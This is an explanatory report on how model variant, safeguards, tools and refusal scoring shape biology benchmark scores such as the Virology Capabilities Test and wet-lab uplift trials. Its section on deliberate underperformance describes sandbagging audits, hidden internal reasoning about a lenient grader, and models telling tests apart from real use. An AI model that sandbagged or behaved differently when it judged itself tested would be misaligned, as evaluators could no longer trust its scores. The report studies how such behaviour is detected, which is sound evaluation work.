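# Differences in model variant, safeguards and tools between biology benchmarks and human trials

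## Two ways of testing a model's biological knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn a lot of biology from their training text. Most of this knowledge is harmless and much of it is useful, but some is dual-use: advice that helps a laboratory study a virus for a vaccine could also help someone start an outbreak. AI companies, governments and outside researchers therefore test how much a model knows and how much it could help. They can give the model questions or computer tasks and score the results, or they can give people access to the model and measure whether they get further than people working without it.

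Results from the two methods often appear side by side under one model name, even though the setups may have differed. One team may have tested a version that never refuses a request, while another tested the public version. One may have given the model a web browser, while another used only a chat window. To compare the results, readers need to know how the setups differed and how much each difference could have changed a result.

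### Biology benchmarks

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or computer tasks that a model completes without human help. Because the set stays the same, testers can run it on each new model and compare scores across years and companies. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological safety tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

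The most important benchmark here is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, developed it to measure how well models help troubleshoot experiments. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and asks what happened or what the researcher should do next. A doctoral student would ask a colleague this kind of question after a web search had failed.

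SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the question set was made. Sixty-eight virologists contributed over 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, and the organisers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

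Each VCT question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the VCT among other question sets. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. A score of 40% on the VCT is therefore much further above chance than 40% on a quiz with four options, where guessing would score about 25%.

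To compare models with humans, SecureBio gave virologists questions that matched their declared specialties. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test launched, scored 43.8% on the whole set and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. An older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, also beat the median virologist. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a higher score of about 54% for an OpenAI model from June 2026, tested without OpenAI's own agent software.

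The test's answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio interprets the result to mean that individual virologists are worse than expected at finding the consensus of their field, while the leading models are surprisingly good at it, presumably because their training text contains the views of so many specialists. So "beats 94% of virologists" means that the model agrees with the panel more often than nearly all virologists do when they work alone. That is still impressive, but it is a narrower claim than "knows more virology than a virologist". The methods in the test are also standard ones that laboratories use every day for good purposes.

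Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the two other question sets that companies most often reported, because it tests tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. In their view, a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add risk, because the tests don't require anyone to find a laboratory, use a pipette or keep cells alive.

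### Uplift trials

An uplift trial is a controlled study that compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. Uplift is what the first group achieves beyond the second. The choice of comparison matters because a novice can make some progress with a search engine and video tutorials, and a model that only repeats what the tutorials show provides no uplift.

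In the standard design, the organisers recruit participants and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms. People differ in patience, dexterity and prior knowledge, but with enough participants, random assignment should make the two arms roughly alike, so a gap in results too large to be luck is due to the model. The outcome is something the participants produce, such as a written plan that graders mark or a dish of living cells.

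Researchers report uplift either as a difference or as a ratio. If 20 people in 100 succeed with the model and 10 in 100 succeed without it, the model has added 10 percentage points, or doubled the success rate. The ratio can mislead when few people succeed, since going from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 also doubles the rate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, or wet lab. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks with a list of goals and almost no instructions. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the day. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

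Human trials like this one are slow. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. A good benchmark costs a similar amount (an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another widely used set), but testers can rerun it on the next model. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

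As of early 2026, it was unclear why models that beat expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting did not significantly improve novices' performance in the laboratory. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

### Configuration

OpenAI's o3 led the VCT when the benchmark launched. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their human trial partly for their VCT scores, and o3 was among them. But the benchmark and the trial may have used different variants of o3, with different safeguards and tools.

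The fuller description is the configuration, which is everything that defines the system tested, including the model variant, snapshot, safeguards, tools, prompting and reasoning effort. The variant may be the production model, which is the version the public uses, with trained refusals and any filters around it. Or it may be a helpful-only model, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. A snapshot is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training or at one release. The safeguards include safety classifiers, which are separate systems that check requests or answers and block or divert those they flag. Tools include web search and the ability to run code. Prompting covers the instructions that testers or users write, and reasoning effort is roughly how much computation the model uses to work through a problem before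 it answers.

The VCT and the wet-lab trial differ in model variant, safeguards and tools. A benchmark like the VCT usually gives one model one question at a time and takes the first answer. In the trial, participants held long conversations, switched between models from three companies and also searched the web. Hong and colleagues ran the trial with safety classifiers off. The model snapshots changed partway through, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out and participants got access to them.

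### Capability ceiling and deployed assistance

The right configuration depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester may want to know the capability ceiling, which is the most a model could contribute with no safeguards and good elicitation (the use of prompting, tools or further training to get a model's best performance). A tester may instead want to know the level of deployed assistance, which is the help a user gets from the product as released.

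Suppose a pharmacist scores 95% on a written exam that tests what she knows about medicines. An inspector then tests what customers can get from her shop by sending in someone without a prescription to ask for a controlled drug, and he leaves with nothing. Both results are right, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the failed purchase that she knows nothing about the drug, or from the exam that anyone can buy it from her.

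The same problem arose when SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. On one hazardous design task, the helpful-only version outperformed every model SecureBio had tested before, while the launch candidate refused the task. Reporting only the refusal would be accurate for the launch candidate but would badly underestimate what the model can do, and reporting only the record score would overstate the help an ordinary subscriber would get. The launch candidate also differed from the product, because OpenAI's content filters were off during the tests.

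Benchmarks do not always measure a model's maximum capability, and uplift trials do not always measure the help that deployed products give. A benchmark score from a production model that refuses half the questions is weak evidence of the model's maximum capability. The wet-lab trial ran with classifiers off, so it did not test the products exactly as the public had them in August 2025. It did not measure the models' maximum capability either. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better tools or more practised users might get more out of the same models. The organiser writing for METR describes such a trial as measuring both the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

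### Other causes of the puzzle

Configuration is one of several possible causes of the gap between VCT scores and laboratory results, and more than one could contribute.

Most obviously, answering questions about lab work is different from doing it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account from the nonprofit that ran the trial, compares the benchmarks to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how someone will drive. Sterile technique is hard to learn from text, and participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial also provides some evidence against relying too heavily on this distinction. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because it depends on practical skill, yet novices managed it far more often than the organisers had expected, even without a model.

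Users' skill is another possible explanation. Experts wrote the VCT questions, so each one contains the details that matter. A novice has to work out which details those are, and then notice when the model's reply is wrong. About two-thirds of the VCT questions include an image, yet 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded one. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using models, even on tasks with no laboratory work. However, participants in the wet-lab trial who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone does not seem to be enough.

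Sometimes the models were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and looked at a step that participants did entirely at the computer. Models often gave bad advice on that step, and many participants carried the resulting error to the bench, where it could be mistaken for poor technique. The same analysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so this cause is hard to separate from configuration. A newer model snapshot might have changed the result even if participants' lab skills had stayed the same.

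The trial could also have missed a real benefit by chance. So few people in either arm finished the core tasks that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, it had only about a 36% probability of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

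## Model variants and snapshots

A model name such as "Claude Opus 4.6" or "GPT-5.5" can refer to more than one version of the weights. Developers save many versions during training and usually run safety tests on several of them, so a benchmark score and a trial result published under the same name can come from different versions.

### From base model to product

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of the biology goes in at this stage. The developer ends up with a base model, which can continue a half-written methods section convincingly but does not reliably answer a question. For Claude Opus 4.6, the public web text ran up to May 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. (A system card is the report a developer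 publishes about a model's training and tests.)

Instruction training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. People or another model can score the answers.

Safety training uses much the same methods as instruction training to teach the model which requests to decline and how to handle borderline ones. The two can overlap, though diagrams of the process usually put safety training second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, a set of written principles and the training of character traits as ways to get "helpful, honest, and harmless" answers, without separating the methods for helpfulness from those for safety.

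Towards the end of development, the developer picks a release candidate, the snapshot it intends to ship. If the last tests go well, the release candidate becomes the production model. The developer may later release updated weights under the same product name, so careful testers record a longer name that identifies the snapshot. For example, when Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to mark answers in one of its own tests, it gave the dated version name claude-opus-4-5-20251101.

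Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released earlier models of this class in the same way. A biology score for Mythos may therefore be good evidence of what the model behind Fable knows, but little evidence of what Fable will do for a user.

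### Where the helpful-only model branches off

Anthropic defines its helpful-only snapshots as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". This could mean that the developer starts from a version with no safety training and trains it only to be helpful, or that it starts from a safety-trained snapshot and trains the refusals away. The word "removed" slightly favors the second reading, as does Anthropic's statement in the Opus 4.6 card that it obtained the helpful-only version for its human trials "from an earlier snapshot", but neither phrase is conclusive.

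The branching point affects what a test of the variant can show. A model that branches off early misses the main line's later training, which may add useful skills as well as refusals. Branching off later gives the variant nearly the same training as the product, but it may also keep some of the product's cautious behavior.

A helpful-only model inherits the developer's pretraining decisions, wherever the branch occurs. If the developer kept certain hazardous papers out of the training text, removing refusals later won't put that knowledge back. SecureBio designed BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, to inform decisions about what to leave out of pretraining and what a model should refuse. OpenAI says that its work on making GPT-6 Astra better aligned ran from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. "Without safeguards" usually means without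 refusals and filters, so the term can apply to a model whose developer took other precautions earlier.

Developers do this because a refusal can hide either a strong ability, as the GPT-5.6 Sol tests showed, or a weak one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives an example of a weak one from outside biology. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so its response didn't show whether it could. The helpful-only version took part and fell well short of the necessary ability.

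### Which snapshot supplies the score

In May 2025 Anthropic tested several safety-trained and several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, along with the release candidates. It generally repeated every test on every snapshot and, where possible, ran the models with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Some snapshots did better on biology and chemistry, others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic gave its leadership every snapshot's scores, while the results in the public system card came from the deployed model unless otherwise stated.

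For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the same three groups, and for the automated biology tests it published the highest score any snapshot reached. It applied the same rule to Opus 5 five months later. The score of 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is labeled only "Opus 4.6", but it may have come from the production model, a helpful-only snapshot or an intermediate version that no customer has used.

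Reporting the highest score from any snapshot on each test is a sensible way to estimate the capability ceiling, because a developer that wants to rule out a danger should look at the strongest version it has. But the published scores may not all come from one model. If a helpful-only snapshot did best on a virology test and the release candidate did best on a design task, the model card would show both top scores, although neither snapshot achieved both.

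Taking the best of several scores also raises the result slightly by chance. SecureBio gives the VCT score of a pre-release GPT-5.5 as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, from at least ten runs through the questions. If the 0.3 is a standard error from ten runs, single runs would have a standard deviation of about one point (0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95). The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if a tester ran five equally good snapshots once each and published the best result, the score would be about one point too high. That is more than the 0.6-point difference between Opus 4.5 (47.7%) and Opus 4.6 (48.3%), which Anthropic calls comparable, but it could not account for a gain of ten points.

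Newer models don't always score higher, even with this selection. On one of Anthropic's longer virology tasks, where Anthropic also takes the best of five attempts, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, lower than the earlier Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Sonnet 4.5 (0.89). Anthropic generally treats the Sonnet line as less capable than Opus.

SecureBio tested OpenAI's models differently. For GPT-5.5, it received two pre-release checkpoints (snapshots) and ran its question sets on the more recent one. OpenAI had switched off its content filters for the tests, but the model was still trained to refuse some requests. It answered every VCT question but refused some of the other tasks. The 52.0% is therefore the average score of a single snapshot that was not a helpful-only model.

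Anthropic looks for the best score that any version of the model achieved, whereas SecureBio reports the score of one named version, so their results on the same benchmark measure slightly different things. On the VCT, this difference in method probably changes the score by a point or two if the snapshots are equally good. It could change the score much more on a task that the production model refuses.

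### A helpful-only model as a stand-in for the product

A helpful-only model may differ from the production model in more than its lack of refusals, although people often treat that as the only difference. If there are other differences, a trial with the helpful-only version may not show exactly how much help the product could give if its safeguards failed.

On three of Anthropic's test tasks for Opus 4.6, refusals hid an ability that the model still had. The company searched about 200 tasks for cases where a later snapshot had done clearly worse than an earlier one, and found eight. Three of these covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In all three, the later safety-trained snapshots scored badly because they refused so often, while the helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly.

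The later snapshots rarely refused two other tasks in the same group, but some still did worse on them than earlier snapshots. Anthropic had no clear explanation, although a quick investigation pointed to benign causes. Further training can evidently change how well a model does a task as well as its willingness to try. A helpful-only model from an earlier point in training may therefore be better or worse than the product at a given task for reasons unrelated to safety.

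The choice of snapshot matters most for human trials, because a trial that has to finish before release must start while the model is still in training. Anthropic gives this as its reason for running the Opus 4.6 trials on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Its automated tests could also cover the final snapshot. The model used in the trials therefore differed from the released model in both its training snapshot and its safety training.

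Anthropic reports that the earlier snapshot and the released model performed similarly on the automated tests, which gave the company confidence that their risk-relevant abilities were comparable. This is reasonable evidence, and probably the best available in the time. But it involves inferring from benchmark scores that the two models would be equally useful to people, and there would be less need for a human trial if benchmark scores were reliable for that purpose.

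Anthropic later found a case in which two models with similar scores differed greatly in usefulness. Opus 5 matched and sometimes beat Claude Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan and run a computational protein-design project. The goal was 30 designs that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 had two attempts at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, after giving up part of the goal, and nothing in the other. It repeatedly got stuck in elaborate checks of its own work.

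Three runs are too few to measure the gap between the models. Anthropic also used an early snapshot of Opus 5, so the released version may do better. Even so, Anthropic relied partly on this experiment when it judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology overall. The same caution applies to assuming that two snapshots are interchangeable because their test scores agree, though two snapshots of one model are likely to be more alike than two different models.

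### Checks for deliberate underperformance

A model may also deliberately underperform without refusing, by giving a vague answer, leaving out a step it could have included or making a mistake. Researchers call this "sandbagging" when it happens on a test. Sandbagging would be a particular problem for helpful-only models, since testers rely on them to show the most a model can do.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only snapshot. Where a test had used a helpful-only model, Anthropic sampled only that model's transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, and for any sign that the tested model had considered such behaviour. It also gave a general concern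 score for anything strange or worrying. A researcher reviewed the grader's findings by hand whenever it gave any score above zero for sandbagging, or at least 3 out of 10 for general concern. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

If the sample was random and the grader never missed a case, finding no cases of a model holding back in 1,000 transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The upper limit for biology alone is higher, because the transcripts also covered cybersecurity and AI research. A model could also hold back on only a few tasks, and a random sample might include very little of its work on them.

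The search for falling scores across snapshots partly covers the possibility of sandbagging. Anthropic flagged a task when an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. This check might detect a model that began to sandbag midway through training, but it would miss one that had done so from the start, because its scores would not have fallen.

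For Opus 5, Anthropic audited 850 transcripts using a process similar to the one it had used for Mythos 5. This time, 500 of them came from automated biology tests of a helpful-only snapshot, which makes the audit more informative for this report. The rest came from cybersecurity tests of the final model and AI-research tests of a near-final snapshot. The grader rated 18 transcripts as at least slightly concerning.

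Sixteen of these were cybersecurity or AI-research tasks in which the model found a way to get more points from the grader but didn't use it because it thought this would be gaming the test, so it scored lower than it could have. The other two were biology design tasks. In one, the model left out some limitations and possible fixes because it decided they were outside the task. In the other, it had trouble with its tools and submitted an answer that differed from the one it had just described. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no sandbagging that would have affected the results. Even if the omitted fixes count as holding back, that is one case in 500.

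A larger limitation is that such audits cover only what the model writes. Anthropic also studied an early snapshot of Opus 5 with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In an expense-auditing task that never mentioned grading, the tool's output included "maybe the grader is lenient", but nothing similar appeared in the model's visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 5 for a different kind of misbehaviour, reports in the same Anthropic card that all the models it examined could distinguish its tests from real use when asked.

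None of this is evidence that Opus 5 or any other model hid biological knowledge. The audits make it unlikely that these two models frequently sandbagged while reasoning about it openly. They are weaker evidence against sandbagging that a model doesn't write about, so a low score from a helpful-only model is less conclusive than a high one.

### How quickly results age

Even a well-chosen model variant becomes outdated, and a human trial can take much longer than a benchmark evaluation. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for eight days in April 2026. In that time it ran four question sets and two collections of computer tasks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and its results appeared months later, in early 2026.

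VCT scores give some idea of how much model performance can change over such a period. The table lists the highest scores and those of several Opus models, with the configuration used for each.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Tester | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio | Full question set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 47.7% | Anthropic | Comparison score in the Opus 4.6 card |
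| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% | Anthropic | Highest across safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots; search tools for knowledge tests |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio | One pre-release checkpoint; filters off, trained refusals kept; extra-high reasoning effort |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% | Anthropic | Comparison score in the Opus 5 card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | Anthropic | Comparison score in the Opus 5 card |
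| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio | Pre-release; filters off; without OpenAI's own agent software |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | Anthropic | Highest across snapshots, including a helpful-only version |

Virology scores rose by about 15 points in the 15 months from o3 to Opus 5, but not steadily. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8, released between November 2025 and May 2026, scored within about a point of each other. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 then scored well above them within two months. Claude Sonnet 5, released at the end of June 2026, scored 45%, hardly more than o3 over a year earlier. A model's release date is therefore a poor predictor of its virology score unless its model line is also known.

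Small differences between Anthropic's and SecureBio's scores mean little, because the two follow different rules about snapshots and may not have scored exactly the same questions. Anthropic describes its version of the VCT as questions that combine text with images, while SecureBio uses the full set, about a third of which has no image. Comparisons within Anthropic's series are more reliable. For Opus 5, Anthropic changed its older virology tests only enough to keep the tools and infrastructure working, so the 12-point gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 probably didn't come from the test setup, although either score could have come from any of several snapshots.

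Comparisons with experts have become less useful for tracking these changes. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the test, the second model to do so in SecureBio's tests after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once a model beats every expert, further improvement shows only in its percentage of correct answers.

By this measure, the wet-lab trial was not badly out of date when it appeared. The Opus model available at the time scored about 4.5 points more than o3, one of the models the participants had used. The gap is at least three times as large for anyone citing the trial in late 2026 as evidence about current models. These score differences don't measure how much more a newer model would help a novice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the errors made during the trial, which is more direct evidence that its result has aged.

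Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in September 2026, so the table's top score, Opus 5's 59%, may no longer be the highest.

Developers don't run a human trial for every new model. Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5 in overall biological capability. Opus 5 has the highest VCT score in the table, but evidence about how much it helps people has to come from trials of other models.

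## How refusals enter a benchmark score

A model's score depends on how testers count the questions it refused to answer, even when they know which snapshot they ran. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 200 questions and gets 91 of the other 130 right. Its score is 45.5% if the testers count refusals as wrong and 70% if they leave them out.

### Two scoring rules

A score that counts refusals as wrong is a raw score, and one that covers only the answered questions is a refusal-corrected score. If r is the share of questions the model refuses and p is its accuracy on the rest, then:

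- raw score = (1 − r) × p
- refusal-corrected score = p

In the example, r is 0.35 and p is 0.70. The two scores are equal only when the model refuses nothing or gets nothing right.

There are good reasons both for counting refusals as failures (the raw score) and for excluding them (the corrected score). *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, uses the raw score so that every model faces the same number of questions and none can improve its score by skipping hard ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues prefer the corrected score for *BioSecBench-Function*, their set of 111 biological data-analysis tasks. They argue that a model can show ability only on the tasks it attempts, so counting refusals as failures would penalise it for its safeguards. Some of their tasks also come from dual-use research, where a refusal may be the right response.

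The raw score is closer to the help users get from a deployed model, since a user whose question is refused usually gets no answer. The corrected score is closer to the capability ceiling, although it covers only part of the test. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored refusals as zero in their trial, which treats a refusal like a wrong answer. The two can have different effects in a laboratory. A novice who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but a confident wrong answer may lead them to spend a week on an experiment that cannot work.

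### The range of possible scores

Neither score is necessarily what the model would have achieved if it had answered everything. That depends on its accuracy on the refused questions, which can be called q:

- accuracy on the full test = (1 − r) × p + r × q

The value of q is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the accuracy on the full test lies between (1 − r)p and (1 − r)p + r. The lower bound is the raw score, and the width of the range is the refusal rate, r.

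If a model refuses 35% of the questions and answers 70% of the rest correctly, its raw score is 0.455, and its accuracy on the full test could be anywhere from 0.455 to 0.805. If the same model refused 90% of the questions, its raw score would be 0.07 and its accuracy on the full test could be anywhere from there to 0.97. The corrected score, which counts only answered questions, is 0.70 in both cases, even though the second range covers almost every possible score.

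The lower limit is a little too low for a multiple-choice test, because a model that knew nothing about the refused questions could still guess some of them correctly. With four options and one right answer, guessing would raise the lower limit in the first case from 0.455 to about 0.54. It would raise the limit much less on the VCT, where guessing rarely succeeds.

A high refusal rate also leaves few answers to average. A model that refuses 90% of a 200-question test answers only 20 questions. The standard error of a 70% score is then about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 if the model answers all 200. Running the test again doesn't help much if the model refuses the same questions each time.

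Readers can work out the range only if the testers publish the refusal rate. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which safeguards were active and how much refusals affected the result, for example by giving the number of refused questions. With that number and either score, a reader can calculate the other score and both limits.

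OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports something close to the upper limit for a multiple-choice set about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Alongside the original score, it gives a second score that counts every refusal as a success, along with every cautious reply that did not fully answer the question. This is useful because if even the second score is below the level that would cause concern, correct answers to the refused questions could not have raised the model to that level. However, OpenAI then says that GPT-5.5 falls short of the 80% expert baseline "when we exclude refusals", which sounds more like the corrected score. The upper limit could still be above 80% when the corrected score is below it.

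### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

In SecureBio's April 2026 tests of pre-release GPT-5.5, any refusals came from the model itself, because OpenAI's filters were off. The table gives the results for all four question sets, each averaged over at least ten runs.

| Test | Coverage | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None |
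| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory methods | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, with written answers | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

The choice of rule does not affect the first two scores and changes the third by less than 0.1 points. World Class Biology has 96 questions, so a refusal rate of 4.9% is about five questions per run. Even there, the range of possible scores is only 4.9 points wide.

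The older models that SecureBio used for comparison refused far more questions than GPT-5.5. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both had higher refusal-corrected scores than GPT-5.5, but on raw scores, which count refusals as wrong, GPT-5.5 was certainly ahead of Opus 4 and almost certainly ahead of GPT-5.4. Opus 4's raw score must be below 10%, even if all its answers were right. GPT-5.4's can't be above 65%, and to match GPT-5.5, it would have needed to get about 99% of its answers right.

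Opus 4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test under the corrected rule. It refused more than half of the questions, so its raw score must be below 50%, compared with GPT-5.5's 56.2%. Opus 4 was nearly a year older than GPT-5.5, and its successor, Opus 4.5, scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5 on the VCT. Opus 4 seems more likely to have answered an easier selection of questions than to have known more molecular biology, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

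SecureBio flags high refusal rates in its charts, showing a model in a fainter colour if it refused more than a quarter of the questions and adding a warning sign if it refused more than 90%. It also describes GPT-5.5's molecular biology score as the highest of any model that answered more than half the test. This cutoff excludes the worst comparisons, but a model that refused 49% of the questions would still pass, and its score could differ by up to 49 percentage points depending on how it would have answered them.

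Three earlier OpenAI models had higher corrected scores than GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology, and each refused about 16% of the questions. The table below gives SecureBio's refusal rates and scores. The 53.2% for GPT-5.5 is assumed to be a corrected score like the others. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above.

| Model | Refused | Refusal-corrected score | Raw score | Possible range |
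|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | 63.2% | 53% | 53–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | 57.2% | 48% | 48–64% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | 56.2% | 47% | 47–63% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% | 51–55% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last of the four models under the corrected rule and second under the raw rule. All four ranges overlap between 53% and 55%, so these results don't show which model would have scored highest if none had refused.

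GPT-5.5's score on this test later rose from 53.2% in April to about 59%, probably for a reason other than refusals. The later figure is inferred from SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which says that the newer model's 68% was about nine points above GPT-5.5. Perfect answers to all the refused questions would have raised the April score to only about 58% if it was a raw score, and to even less if it had already been corrected for refusals. The model version or the software around it may have differed. OpenAI says that the April checkpoints differed slightly from the model it released.

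### Rankings that change with the rule

Wang and colleagues scored 22 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives a model its prompts and tools) under both rules, running each combination three times on every task. Claude Opus 5 came first under the corrected rule with 50.3%. Under the raw rule it fell to 42.3%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 came first with 44.1%. Counting refusals as failures lowered scores by 7.0 points on average, with reductions ranging from 0 to 14.0 points. One of the Opus 4.8 combinations fell from third place to eleventh.

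Refusal rates differed mainly by company. OpenAI's models refused 31.4% of attempts and Anthropic's refused 24.6%, compared with 3.9% for Google's and 0.68% for xAI's. These figures include both refusals by the model itself and requests that the company's filters blocked, and a task left unanswered for either reason is scored the same way.

The ranking of Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 depends on the tasks they refused. Opus 5 refused 17% of its attempts and Grok refused 0.6%. If Grok had succeeded on all of its refused attempts, it would have scored 44.7%. Opus 5, which scored 42.3%, would have matched that by succeeding on about one in seven of the attempts it refused. It succeeded on about half of those it answered, so it was probably the more capable system on this benchmark, unless the refused tasks were much harder than the others. Grok still completed more of the tasks in the form available to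 users.

### Which questions a model refuses

Safeguards are designed to block particular questions, so refusals aren't random and the corrected score can be a biased estimate of accuracy on the whole test. The error is r × (p − q), the refusal rate multiplied by the difference between the model's accuracy on the questions it answered and the accuracy it would have had on those it refused.

If the refused questions are harder for the model, the corrected score is too high. With p = 0.70, r = 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.50 on the refused questions, the model would have scored 0.63 on the full test, seven points below its corrected score. If the refused questions are easier and the model would have scored 0.90 on them, its full score would be 0.77. If the model refuses 90% of the test, the same two accuracies on the refused questions give full scores of 0.52 and 0.88.

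The biology questions a model refuses could be either harder or easier for it than the ones it answers. Questions about sensitive work may depend on specialised knowledge that few people have written down, or that the developer removed from the training text. But well-known pathogens have a large literature, and a question that mentions one may be both easy to answer and likely to trigger a refusal. A model may also be more likely to refuse when it understands what a question is about.

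The danger of a task does not reliably predict whether a model will refuse it. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio tested models on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. The refusal rate was higher on the routine tasks in nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and harness. LatchBio concludes that refusals depended more on a task's wording than on the underlying biology. But most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, so the trained refusals that SecureBio observed with filters off may follow a different pattern.

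A result from Wang and colleagues shows how much a corrected score can overstate ability. On a category of 13 tasks, Opus 4.8 had a corrected score of 100% in one harness and 58% in another. Its raw scores were 38% and 36%, so it produced almost the same number of correct answers in both. The corrected score was higher in the first harness because refusals there excluded tasks that the model attempted and failed in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that no standard correction can remove the effect of refusals, because the effect varies in size and direction between configurations.

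The correction seems to have worked better on medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Fable 5 with three other models on eight benchmarks. Fable 5 moved from last place to first on every benchmark where it refused more than a negligible share of questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, and all three other models got 215 of those (83%) right.

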